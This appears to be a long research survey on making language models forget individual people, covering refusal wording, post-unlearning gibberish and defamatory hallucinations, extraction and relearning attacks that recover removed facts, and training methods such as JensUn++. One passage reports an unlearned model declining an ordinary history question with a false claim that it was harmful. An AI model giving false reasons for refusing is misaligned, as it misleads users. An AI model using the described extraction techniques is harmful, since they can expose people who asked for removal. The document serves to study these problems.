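| "I don't know" | Only if the link is gone | Hardly | Little, if the model says the same about similar people |
| "I can't help identify this person" | Yes | Hardly | That somebody is protected, unless the model says it about every private person |

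### Nonsense and invention

In July 2026, Peleg and colleagues measured how often unlearned models reply with gibberish. They made two models with three billion parameters forget the four SUITE topics one after another, then asked about those topics. Another language model judged the replies, and its verdicts differed from human raters' in only 4 of 278 cases.

| Method | Gibberish, Llama | Gibberish, Ministral |
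|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| GradDiff | 84% | 94% |
| PDU | 80% | 58% |
| JensUn | 77% | 73% |
| NPO | 25% | 13% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% |

JensUn and JensUn++ both train the model to refuse, but only JensUn++ makes it refuse reliably. JensUn trained its models to reply "No idea", but they often repeated the first word and wrote "NoNoNo". One reply that began with "No" became "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani".

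Gibberish is useless to the user, and it can still leak the answer. When asked which biochemistry expert on Apple's board had advised Steve Jobs about his cancer treatment, the PDU model repeated "roche genentech ceo". The correct answer was Arthur Levinson, who had been chief executive of Genentech.

NPO's lower figures don't mean that its replies were good. The raters had instructions to count a reply as gibberish only if nobody could follow it as language, so fluent but false replies passed. When asked the same question about Jobs, the NPO model named two other people.

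Such inventions can be worse than the fact they replace. Another question described Britney Spears, without naming her, as a pop icon who later spent 13 years under legal guardianship, and asked which 2007 incident became the defining image of her crisis. The original model correctly answered that she had shaved her head. The NPO model answered with a sexual scandal, and the GradDiff model's reply mentioned allegations of child abuse. Peleg and colleagues classify replies like these as harmful hallucinations. Anyone who recognizes Spears from the question will connect the claim to her, even though the reply doesn't name her either. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such claims occur.

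Models that have unlearned nothing also make false claims about people. In 2023, ChatGPT said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been found guilty in a bribery case. According to his lawyers, Hood was the person who had reported the bribes (Fortune, 2023). The model had connected him to the right case but reversed his role. Partial unlearning could plausibly cause the same kind of mistake if a model still connects a person to an event but loses what the person did.

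### Is "I am unable to verify this information" true?

To find a natural refusal for JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues asked the original models about things they could not know. One question was what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on May 12, 1863. Another asked for the currency of Thalvoria, a country that doesn't exist. They took each model's typical reply, put "Unfortunately," in front of it and trained the model to give that reply about the forgotten topics:

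- **Llama:** "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."
- **Ministral:** "Unfortunately, I can't assist with that."
- **Qwen:** "Unfortunately, I cannot answer this question."

These replies are worth copying because a model that had never read about Teld should treat a question about her much as it treats one about Thalvoria.

But the three sentences make different claims. Llama's is literally true, because a model without a search tool can't verify anything. Llama can't verify the year of Julius Caesar's assassination either, yet it answers that question. Saying that it can't verify who named the moss therefore implies that it has no information about the moss, which may be false.

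Peleg and colleagues found that some of the information remained in the models after unlearning. After JensUn++, the Llama model revealed none of the 25 facts about the *Challenger* disaster, but after some further training it revealed 16% of them. In a harsher test, they further trained three models that had unlearned all four topics, using only questions the models were supposed to still be able to answer. The models then revealed between 11% and 23% of the forgotten facts, although this training was not meant to reteach them. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* likewise reports that a little further training restores the original behavior of models that appear to have forgotten.

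A surviving trace doesn't by itself make the reply dishonest. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue can honestly say "I can't remember", even if the name comes back an hour later. But that person has tried to remember and failed, while the unlearned model may not have tried at all, since its training ties the reply to the topic regardless of what the model knows. After training on direct questions alone, the model also gave this reply about the shuttle's first flight, which it was supposed to remember.

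It makes more sense to hold the developer responsible for a false reply, because the developer chose the words. "I can't answer that" is true whether or not the model retains a trace of the person. "I don't know" is more likely to be false, and "I have no information about this person" is even more likely to be.

A refusal can also give a false reason. When asked which doctor had blamed the strange behavior of girls in Salem on the "Evil Hand", the NPO model responded that it couldn't provide information that promotes harmful or discriminatory behavior. This was an ordinary history question, and the response would mislead the user about why the model had declined.

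### When the refusal identifies the person

An honest refusal can reveal what the developer wanted to hide. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that has unlearned the connection between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant answers questions about other patients normally but refuses to answer about this one, the refusal reveals the connection.

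They tested this on three models with seven to eight billion parameters, using three unlearning methods that teach a model to refuse. They had access only to the models' written replies and to questions about facts the models had kept. By comparing refusals across many people and topics, they identified the forgotten entity every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions.

The conditions favored the attacker because the datasets were small, the forgotten entity also appeared in facts the model had kept, and many of the forgotten questions followed standard patterns. An outsider who didn't know whom to ask about would have to search much longer. But that does little to protect Teld, because somebody who wants to know whether she asked for removal already has her name.

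Wrong answers seem to hide a removal better. Mou, Deepak and colleagues used GradDiff in *FUMA* to make models forget a single question and answer, and checked that the models still gave plausible replies. They then showed GPT-4 five questions with the model's answers and asked it to pick the forgotten one. It succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An attacker who could inspect the model's parameters succeeded 99% of the time, so wrong answers don't hide a removal in a model that people can download.

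It is harder to hide that a model has unlearned something at all. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to tell unlearned models from original ones and reached over 90% accuracy even with questions unrelated to the forgotten material. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. Detection reveals that something was removed, which is much less sensitive than whom the removal concerned.

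The wording that Peleg and colleagues chose may add to the problem. They put "Unfortunately," before the usual reply because, after further training, 16% of the facts came back with the word and 48% without it. But if a model uses the word in replies about forgotten people and not in replies about Thalvoria, a user can tell the two apart. Nobody has tested whether models do this.

The person who asked for removal has the opposite interest, because she wants evidence that it happened. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, try to give the company that evidence without showing it to outsiders. They score a reply by how much less likely it has become:

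G = average over the reply's tokens of (log p_original − log p_unlearned).

A G that is high on Teld's data and near zero on everyone else's is evidence that unlearning affected the right material. When a user asks a question, the original model drafts a reply and the system computes G for the draft. If G is above a threshold, the system rejects the draft and the original model writes another without the words that pushed G above it.

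Tiwary and colleagues scored how well an attacker could tell replies about forgotten material from ordinary ones, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 0.5 (perfect). Across 11 unlearning methods, the score ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 without this system and from 0.11 to 0.15 with it. So the system helped most with the methods that had the highest scores and didn't help those with the lowest.

This approach makes the answers less honest, because if the original model can't use the words "Mara Teld", its next draft may well name another botanist. The company must also keep running a model that contains everything Teld wanted removed, so this is suppression, however good the evidence looks.

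### The names ChatGPT wouldn't say

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". It would stop partway through an answer, delete what it had written and display "I'm unable to produce a response." Willison (2024) lists five other names that did the same: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The block affected only the consumer apps. Programmers who used OpenAI's models directly could still get the names, so the models had not forgotten these people.

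Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the halts to a hard-coded filter and suggests that Hood's was the first name on it. 404 Media reported that typing a blocked name anywhere in a conversation ended the conversation, as did asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake, as The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports. OpenAI fixed the error for that name, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that other names still caused it.

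The filter matched names, not people. ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild", even though some users suspected that the filter was protecting David Mayer de Rothschild, a film producer. The filter also blocked everybody else called David Mayer. None of these reports mentions a systematic test using descriptions. Such a filter would presumably let ChatGPT discuss "the law professor at George Washington University whom a chatbot falsely accused", as long as Turley's name never appeared. If a user asked for the professor's name, the answer would probably stop where the name belonged, confirming that the name was on the list.

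The block also drew attention to the people it covered. Journalists soon noticed that Hood and Turley had both complained about false accusations by ChatGPT, and repeated those accusations to explain the error. David Mayer became briefly famous because ChatGPT would not say the name. Au and colleagues needed a carefully designed search to find what a model had forgotten, but ordinary users found the blocked names within days because the error message was so unusual.

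### Declining openly without pointing at anyone

Developers' published guidelines for model behavior rule out some of the four replies. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them not to tell even white lies or create false impressions with technically true statements. Claude may decline to share something and need not always explain why, but it should be open about declining. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to mislead users, either with untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the users' understanding.

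Giving a deliberately wrong name clearly breaks both sets of rules, however well it protects Teld. "I am unable to verify this information" is borderline under Anthropic's rule because it can be literally true and still leave the user with a false impression. "I can't help identify this person" complies, but if the model gives that answer only about Teld, the user can infer that Teld asked for removal.

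A developer can avoid this conflict by making the refusal a general rule. If a model declines to identify any private person from a description, it gives the same reply about Teld as about a gardener who never asked to be forgotten. Intelligence agencies do the same when they refuse to confirm or deny a report, whether or not it is true. The drawback is that the model could no longer tell a visitor who designed the rose beds at Orvel, even if the designer would welcome the credit.

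If removal has worked, "I don't know who named it" is the better reply for an obscure botanist like Teld. It's true, and it doesn't stand out, because models often fail to recognize obscure botanists. The same reply about Britney Spears would be suspicious, because a model that can identify every other famous singer would obviously have learned about her too. For a celebrity, the model would be more believable and reveal less if it openly refused to discuss just the sensitive subject, such as her medical history, and treated other celebrities the same way.

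## How can a test tell remembering from guessing and reasoning?

An unlearned model that answers "Mara Teld" when given a description may have remembered her, guessed, or deduced the name from other facts. A tester can separate memory from guessing and reasoning by giving the same questions to the original model, the unlearned model, and a reference model that never saw the entity. The reference model can also guess and reason, so if the unlearned model does better than it, the difference probably comes from memory.

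### Which facts belong in the test?

Which answers count as failures depends on why the information was removed. Under the retraining standard, the model may name Teld if the reference model could also have worked out her name. Under the outcome standard, every correct answer is a failure, so the tester should report the unlearned model's score without subtracting anything. For the association standard, the tester should also repeat the questions with Teld's biography in the prompt, to check that the model can still use it.

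The removal request is a poor source of test facts because it can omit facts the model has learned and include facts it never learned. A test based on it would miss the omitted facts and count the never-learned ones as forgotten. Kim and colleagues instead take the test facts from the original model. Their system, CONFS, prompts the model for everything it has learned about a person, splits the answer into single facts and prompts for more detail on each. It keeps the facts that the model repeats consistently over several attempts. A false statement stays on the list if the model repeats it, which is sensible because a false claim can also hurt Teld. But the list will omit facts that the model has learned but can't recall without a cue.

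Some facts on the list may be ones the model should keep. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) audited MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget a collection of news articles or books. It found that about a third of the facts extracted from the texts to forget also appeared in the texts to keep, including the year Orkney became part of Scotland.

Dropping questions about shared facts from the news test cut the number of leaks by 71–73%, partly because the test then had 69,609 questions instead of 126,224. But for one version of gradient ascent, leaks per question also fell, from 10.5% to 5.3%, so shared facts still explain much of the apparent failure. The audit is approximate, since a manual check found that only 76% of the facts extracted from the news and 61% of those from the books were accurate.

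The same figures show why the original model must also be tested. It fully answered 4,688 of the 69,609 questions, and after gradient ascent the model fully answered 3,702, so the method removed about a fifth of what the test could detect. Without the original model's score, the result after gradient ascent would look like 95% forgetting.

### Descriptions that fit thousands of people, or one

A vague description tests guessing more than recognition, so a tester needs descriptions that range from vague to specific. Specificity is usually measured in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so a clue that fits N of the world's eight billion people supplies log₂(8 billion / N) bits, and singling out one person takes about 33 bits. Even ITIF's *33 bits nonsense* (2011), which criticizes privacy advocates' claims about identifying information, accepts the basic idea.

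The table applies it to Teld with assumed numbers of people.

| Description | People it fits | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A botanist | 100,000 | 16.3 |
| A botanist who directs a garden | 3,000 | 21.3 |
| A garden director who named a plant after a relative | 10 | 29.6 |
| The director of the Orvel garden, who named an alpine moss after her sister | 1 | 32.9 |

Clues that overlap supply less than their sum. If a and b are two clues,

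I(a and b) = I(a) + I(b | a),

where I(b | a) is what b adds for somebody who already knows a. Suppose that everyone who directs a botanical garden is a botanist. "Garden director" then supplies 21.3 bits and "botanist" 16.3, which would add up to more than enough to identify one person. But "botanist" adds nothing to "garden director", and 3,000 candidates remain. In a more everyday example from The Noisy Channel's *privacy and information theory* (2008), somebody's employer and city already reveal a good deal about their education and salary.

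Clues of the same type can also differ in value. Cook (2017) points out in *Quantifying the information content of personal data* that a US postal code reveals more about someone in a thinly populated area than about someone in a city. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook adds up the average information in a person's postal code, sex and date of birth and gets 29.7 bits, assuming they are independent. That is more than the 28 bits needed to single out one American in 1990, yet Latanya Sweeney, using that year's census, found that these details identified only 87% of Americans. A tester should therefore estimate how many people each complete description fits rather than add up standard values for its parts.

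A model is also more likely to name some people than others. If it already answers "Taylor Swift" to one in 16 vague questions about singers, about four more bits of information may be enough to make her its main guess. For an obscure botanist, even a description that fits only her may not get the model to name her. The most informative result is a rise in correct answers as the descriptions narrow, without the same rise in the reference model.

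The tester should switch off web search, because a model with search could identify Teld without having stored anything about her. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar process, in which an automated system uses language models to profile anonymous writers from their posts and match them to known identities.

### Scoring the leak

The three results can be combined into one score:

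leak = (unlearned − reference) / (original − reference).

Suppose the unlearned model names the entity for 36% of the descriptions, the reference model for 25% and the original for 80%. The leak is (36 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 0.2, so the unlearned model has kept a fifth of the original's advantage over the reference model, which never saw the entity. A leak of 0 means the unlearned model matches the reference, a leak of 1 means it matches the original, and a negative leak means it does worse than the reference.

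With 100 questions, chance alone could put that 0.2 anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to about 0.13 to 0.27. The score is also unreliable when the original model scores barely higher than the reference, because the tester is dividing by a number close to zero.

Retrained models also differ from one another. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) train several reference networks from different random starting points and compare the unlearned network with the whole group. They use small image networks, for which training several references is practical.

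Someone testing a leading language model could instead use a model whose training data predate the entity, if a comparable one exists, or estimate the rate of lucky guesses by asking about invented botanists. Either substitute makes the score less certain. The reference model must also be roughly as good at reasoning as the unlearned model, so the test should include deductions about unrelated people to check whether unlearning has damaged the model's reasoning.

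### Changing the question and the format

Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, test 400 questions about invented authors with five types of prompt.

| Type | What the prompt does |
|---|---|
| Original | Asks the benchmark's question unchanged |
| Paraphrase | Asks for the same fact in other words |
| Indirect | Gives the author's name and asks for general information |
| Clue | Gives part of the question, or asks for the missing information |
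| Extraction | Presses the model to reproduce the answer or make its best guess |

With several templates for the last three types, this comes to 4,400 answers per model. Many of the benchmark's questions describe an author and ask for the full name, so the original, paraphrase and clue prompts can test recognition. The prompts that Yu and colleagues call indirect can't, because they contain the name. A test for Teld would also need questions that identify her only by clues and ask about something else, such as her garden.

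The tester also needs both open and multiple-choice questions, since a model can pass one and fail the other, as the reversal-curse experiments showed. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that a model may choose wrongly from a list because it has lost the fact, because its preferences among the options have shifted, or because it can no longer produce coherent text.

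In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model was guessing by giving it a way to decline. The model, unlearned with NPO, got 26% of four-option questions about hazardous biology right, about what guessing would give. When they added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. But its answers to open questions were gibberish, which suggests that it hadn't learned when to decline.

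The tester should run each format with reasoning on and off. Even with reasoning off, a correct answer may not come from memory alone. The reference model is again the best control because it can make the same deductions from the facts that both models still hold.

### Asking more than once

A model usually chooses each word partly at random, so a single answer can miss a name that the model produces only occasionally. If it names the entity with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

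1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 5%, the chance of producing the name at least once in 20 tries is about 64%. The reference model needs the same number of tries, because its chance of a lucky guess also grows with more tries. If it guesses the name on 1% of tries, it has about an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20.

Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 200 answers to each question and used them to estimate how often a smaller batch would contain a leak. If c of n answers reveal the fact, the estimated chance that a batch of k contains at least one of them is

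1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This makes better use of the data than generating a single batch of k.

The experiment tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on invented authors, and the results include a retrained reference model. The table shows how often at least one answer contained the correct fact. The leak scores are calculated from these figures.

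| Model | One try | 128 tries | Leak, one try | Leak, 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 62.2% | 0 | 0 |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 83.5% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 60.2% | −1.01 | −0.08 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 4.1% | −1.41 | −2.20 |

The retrained model, which is the reference and never saw these authors, reached 62.2%, probably because many of the questions have answers that a model can guess, such as an author's field. Without that reference, LoUK's rise from 4.9% to 60.2% would look like a serious failure. NPO's leak score does rise with more tries, so the extra answers revealed some memory that a single answer had not.

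RULE-GradDiff, designed to withstand repeated sampling, scores far below the reference. It reveals almost nothing, but it also doesn't make guesses that a model with no knowledge of the topic would get right. An outsider who noticed this could infer that somebody had removed the topic.

Sampling settings can also affect whether a name appears. One question gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name, which was Moshe Ben-David. When the researchers restricted the NPO model to its most likely next words, none of 128 answers contained the name, but it appeared once they lifted the restriction. The retrained model's closest answer was "Amos Golan" in both settings.

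### What did the model add to the prompt?

A correct claim is evidence of memory, and so counts as a leak, only if it is neither stated in the prompt nor inferable from it with general knowledge. If the prompt says that a botanist directs the Orvel garden, the model can repeat this, or add that she probably manages gardeners, without remembering Teld. The judge, a person or another model, should mark each claim as stated, inferable, or new. Running the prompt on the reference model helps settle doubtful cases.

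A program that only searches for the name will get some cases wrong. Yu and colleagues' prompt "Tell me about Hsiao Yun-Hwa" already contains the answer to the question about her name, so if the model replied that it knew nothing about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the program would still count a leak.

Measuring shared wording has the opposite weakness, because a wrong answer can repeat much of the correct sentence. Across the five prompt types, Yu and colleagues found that NPO's answers never matched the correct ones exactly but had an average word overlap of 0.268 with them. They take this as a sign of partial recovery, but their retrained reference had an overlap of 0.386 on the original questions. NPO's overlap could therefore come entirely from stock phrases such as "The author's full name is".

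### Similar people who should stay

A model that refuses every question about botanists would pass all the tests so far. The test therefore needs questions about people similar to Teld, such as her sister, other garden directors and other botanists who named plants after relatives. In SUITE, Peleg and colleagues sort the topics the model should keep into 16 levels, from the closest to the most distant, and leave the five most distant levels out of training. They also include questions that only superficially resemble the forgotten ones, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters, when the forgotten question is how many seconds *Challenger* flew.

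The comparison should also account for fame. Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025) reports that facts were harder to erase from an open model when they appeared more often in its training text, which the researchers could search. A test that compares a forgotten celebrity with obscure people the model was not made to forget could not separate the effect of unlearning from that of fame.

### Bringing facts back by retraining

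Further training can reveal facts that no question elicits, but it can also teach the model those facts again, so a correct answer might come from the test itself. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this problem.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tell remembering from guessing and reasoning by splitting the removed facts into two independent sets, T and V. They train the unlearned model on T and then ask about V. If learning T doesn't help a model guess V, any knowledge of V that returns must have survived the unlearning. For example, knowing when one event happened barely helps in guessing the exact year of an unrelated event. The sets must be independent because if T stated that Ilse has a sister called Mara, a model could deduce that Mara's sister is Ilse.

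Researchers tried to remove facts from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model using RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. They then retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. For three sets of facts from the model's original training, the retrained model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

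The 88% is a plain ratio that doesn't subtract guesses. If the original model scored 80% and guessing among four options gave 25%, recovering 88% would mean a score of 70.4% and, after subtracting guesses, a leak of 0.83. The correction matters more for the fourth set, birth years of invented people the model had learned through fine-tuning. After GradDiff and training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so these methods may have left almost nothing to recover. Unlearning tests on invented people may therefore make a method look better than it would be for real people.

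Deeb and Roger also trained a model to hide some birth years and keep others, which should make the hidden ones harder to restore. They froze the layers that held the facts, so the facts were still there. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the hidden birth years from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

Retraining questions in a test of recognition should ask for names. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), models first unlearned ten invented authors. The researchers then trained the models further, either on other facts about those authors or on questions that gave the birthplace and date of birth of different authors and asked for their names. The name questions consistently restored the forgotten names better, although they never mentioned the forgotten authors. After unlearning by 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few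 updates on name questions brought names back, while many updates on the other facts brought back none. A tester who retrained a model only on the rest of Teld's biography could wrongly conclude that her name was gone.

Recovery of a forgotten fact after unrelated training is easier to interpret, because such training can't teach the fact. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that unrelated training tended to move a network's parameters back along the path they took during unlearning, more than random drift would explain.

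### Average or worst case?

An average can hide a serious leak. If one of 100 questions always reveals Teld's name and the other 99 never do, the average is 1%, but anyone who finds the right question gets the name every time. SUITE avoids this by using the worst-case score for forgotten facts, but Peleg and colleagues average the scores for knowledge the model should keep. The difference is reasonable because losing one fact about another botanist usually does little harm.

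But worst-case scores grow with the size of the test. If each of 15 rewordings has an independent 2% chance of producing a lucky guess, at least one will succeed 26% of the time. Scores from tests with different numbers of rewordings or tries are therefore not comparable, and the reference model must be tested on the same set. For Teld, the most useful report would give the worst-case leak for each fact, and the average to show how easily an ordinary user would come across the leak.

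### What questions alone cannot prove

Questioning a model can show that it still leaks a name, but can't prove that it has forgotten it. If the name appears in none of 200 independent answers to one question, the true rate for that question could still be as high as 1.5%, and the test gives no direct evidence about other questions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a stronger limit on tests of a model's outputs. Any model that passes such a test can be modified by adding to one of its hidden layers everything the original model computed there before forgetting, and connecting the additions to the output with weights of zero. The modified model gives exactly the same outputs on every input, so it gets the same score on any test of outputs. But a simple classifier that reads the hidden layer can still recover all the information.

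As a practical example, they planted a trigger in an image network's training data, so that any image containing it fooled the network. Editing one layer cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but the trigger worked again after one to ten steps of further training. In a network that had never learned the trigger, the same training left the success rate near zero. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) likewise found that methods with about the same score after unlearning in language models differed in how quickly the knowledge returned.

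Looking inside the model makes the test harder to fool. Bhattacharjee and colleagues train simple classifiers on every layer and compare the results with those for retrained networks rather than with zero, because a retrained network can still represent something it never saw if it resembles things the network was trained on. Internal tests can also fail. Deeb and Roger point out that such classifiers find little in models unlearned with RMU, although users can still extract the knowledge with carefully written prompts. Their own retraining test could miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the model.

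Proof that data has been removed from a model has to come from how the model was computed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers that use the training data only through sums, so they could subtract one person's data from the sums and recheck the few choices that might change. In 2,400 deletions, the result matched full retraining up to rounding error. But the version that allowed deletion from every part classified only 49% of images correctly on a standard test, and nobody has a comparable way to build a capable language model.

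## How can a model be trained to forget along the chosen routes?

To train a model not to name Mara Teld when given a description, a developer can include such descriptions in the unlearning data. In the clearest comparison so far, this choice of data mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm. All the methods below start from a model that has already been trained, when it is too late to filter the original training data.

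### Adding reverse questions

Peleg and colleagues made a small Llama model forget the *Challenger* disaster using two datasets. The first contained direct questions to forget and questions about related subjects to keep. The second, the SUITE training set, added 25 reverse questions to forget and a wider range of questions to keep. In the table, the figure before each arrow comes from the first dataset and the figure after it from SUITE.

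| Method | Facts revealed by reverse questions | Facts revealed by direct or indirect questions | Correct answers to questions it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 92% → 0% | 28% → 12% | 40.8% → 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% → 24% | 24% → 20% | 39.5% → 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% → 96% | 80% → 68% | 46.9% → 49.8% |
| GradDiff | 8% → 0% | 12% → 4% | 23.8% → 45.2% |
| JensUn | 12% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 45.7% → 49.1% |
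| JensUn++ | 4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 47.1% → 50.5% |

With reverse questions in the training data, NPO went from blocking almost none of them to blocking all of them. PDU improved too, but 36% of the facts were still revealed by at least one question. GradDiff's larger gain was in retaining other knowledge, with the model now answering 45.2% of the other questions correctly, close to the original model's 51.1%.

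RMU hardly improved. It trains the model's internal activity M(x) on a question x towards a random vector, by minimizing

‖M(x) − c × u‖²,

where u is the random vector and c sets its size. On questions to keep, it holds M(x) close to its original value. One possible reason for the failure is that "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" resembles questions about other shuttles, whose internal activity RMU has to preserve.

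The comparison changed both the questions to forget and the questions to keep at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The reverse questions in the test were also rewordings of the 25 in the training data, so a model could pass by learning not to answer "Challenger" when asked about a shuttle accident. The result doesn't show whether the model would still name the shuttle from a clue that wasn't in the training data.

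The wording from which the model first learned a fact may also matter. If the web states a fact in many wordings and in both orders, the model probably has several ways to reach it. This would fit Ai2's finding that the more often a fact appears, the harder it is to erase. But these experiments didn't vary the original wording, so we can't tell from them whether variety makes a fact harder to remove than plain repetition does.

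### Where forgetting should stop

A model learns where the forgotten subject ends from the questions to keep, known as the retain set. As Peleg and colleagues put it, the retain set defines the effective forget set. If every training question that contains "Challenger" calls for a refusal, the model isn't trained to distinguish the disaster from the shuttle, or the shuttle from the Challenger Deep in the Pacific.

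This is why SUITE's training data includes questions about the shuttle itself and questions that share only a word or a form with the forgotten ones.

Even with this training, performance dropped most on the facts nearest the target. In a larger experiment, Peleg and colleagues removed all four SUITE topics from the Llama model, one after another. The table shows averages over the four topics.

| Method | Facts that some question still revealed | Correct answers, nearest facts | Correct answers, all questions to keep |
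|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 44.0% | 53.2% |
| GradDiff | 38% | 17.3% | 47.4% |
| NPO | 29% | 24.0% | 43.3% |
| PDU | 33% | 30.7% | 51.8% |
| JensUn | 14% | 25.3% | 50.0% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 38.7% | 51.6% |

The overall average can hide this damage. GradDiff lost about a tenth of its correct answers overall but three fifths of those about the nearest facts. JensUn++ kept the most answers about the nearest facts but still lost about an eighth of them here and a quarter in a Ministral model.

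### A training set for Mara Teld

Suppose a developer has chosen the association standard, which removes stored links but still lets the model reason from the prompt. A small training set might look like this.

| Prompt | Reply to train | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Which garden does Mara Teld direct? | I don't know. | Remove the link from her name to a fact |
| Who directs the Orvel garden? | I don't know. | Remove the link from a fact to her name |
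| Which botanist named an alpine moss after her sister? | I don't know. | Do the same for a description |
| Which garden does the botanist who named an alpine moss after her sister direct? | I don't know. | Remove the link between two facts about her |
| In which valley is the Orvel garden? | The original model's answer | Protect the garden |
| Who directs the Linden garden? | The original model's answer | Protect questions of the same form |
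| Which botanist named a moss after his teacher? | The original model's answer | Protect similar botanists |
| Where do alpine mosses grow? | The original model's answer | Protect the words in her description |
| Mara Teld directs the Orvel garden. Which garden does she direct? | The Orvel garden. | Preserve the use of facts in the prompt |
| A botanist directs the Orvel garden and named an alpine moss after her sister. What might her working day involve? | An ordinary answer | Preserve reasoning about a description |

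The last two rows go beyond SUITE, and they matter because a model trained only on refusals after Teld's name or description will probably learn to refuse whenever either appears. Training the model to answer a question when the fact is in the prompt, and to refuse the same question when it isn't, teaches it to base its reply on where the information came from. As described earlier, Peng and colleagues restored a similar ability by adding examples with the facts in the prompt.

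Each prompt needs several rewordings. For SUITE, one AI model wrote the training versions and another wrote the test versions, so that a model couldn't pass by learning a particular writing style. The developer should also keep some clues about Teld out of training and use them only in the test. If the model no longer names her when asked who directs the garden, but still names her when asked about an award that was left out of training, it has learned little more than to refuse the prompts it was trained on.

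### Refusing even after a partial answer

To train refusals on the target and unchanged outputs elsewhere, JensUn++ measures the difference between two sets of next-word probabilities, p and q, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q) / 2.

KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. JS is zero when p and q are identical and can't exceed log 2, unlike the loss in gradient ascent, which can grow without limit.

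For the questions to keep, the method minimizes

L_keep = average over questions of Σ_t w_t × JS(p_new, p_original),

where t counts the tokens of the answer. The weight w_t gives half the total to the first token, because a wrong first word can derail everything after it. For the questions to forget, the loss has the same form, but a fixed refusal replaces the original model's probabilities.

A model that reliably refuses at the start of an answer may still finish an answer that someone else has begun. JensUn++ therefore also trains on partial answers. For "Who directs the Orvel garden?", it might place the word "Mara" at the start of the reply and train the model to continue with "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." It would also train the model to begin the reply with "Unfortunately", so that the model learns to refuse at every position in the partial answer.

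The two losses pull with different strengths as training proceeds. At first the model still matches its original outputs, so the loss for forgetting dominates. Later the model has learned to refuse, and the loss for keeping takes over. The method balances them by minimizing

λ_f × α × L_forget + λ_k × L_keep, with α = ‖g_keep‖ / (‖g_forget‖ + ε).

g_keep and g_forget are the gradients, which show how strongly each loss would change the model's outputs. α scales the forgetting loss so that neither loss overwhelms the other. λ_f and λ_k are fixed weights, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

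JensUn++ mainly breaks the stored link between a name and its facts, in both directions. After the Llama model had unlearned all four topics, reverse questions recovered none of the facts, down from 91% before. Questions in French or Spanish, role-play and other tricks recovered no further facts from that model and one more from Ministral. The last topic, Britney Spears's conservatorship, was the least secure, with 12% of its facts still reachable. When Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics at once instead of one by one, 0% to 10% of the facts remained reachable, depending on the model.

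The method also blocked indirect questions, although SUITE's training data contained none. The model may be refusing the whole topic, and further training brought some facts back. Peleg and colleagues didn't test whether the model could still use a forgotten fact that a user supplied.

### Damping the activity that an entity causes

Mahmood and colleagues' method, ERUF, tries to find and weaken the pattern of internal activity associated with an entity. Since a name or a description might produce the same pattern, weakening it could in principle block the stored link between them in both directions.

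The first step is to record the model's activity on many prompts about the target and on prompts about other entities. After putting the measurements on a common scale, the method computes a direction

d = average activity for the target − average activity for the others.

The second group needs to include similar entities, because if it contained only recipes and weather reports, the direction for Taylor Swift might represent singers in general.

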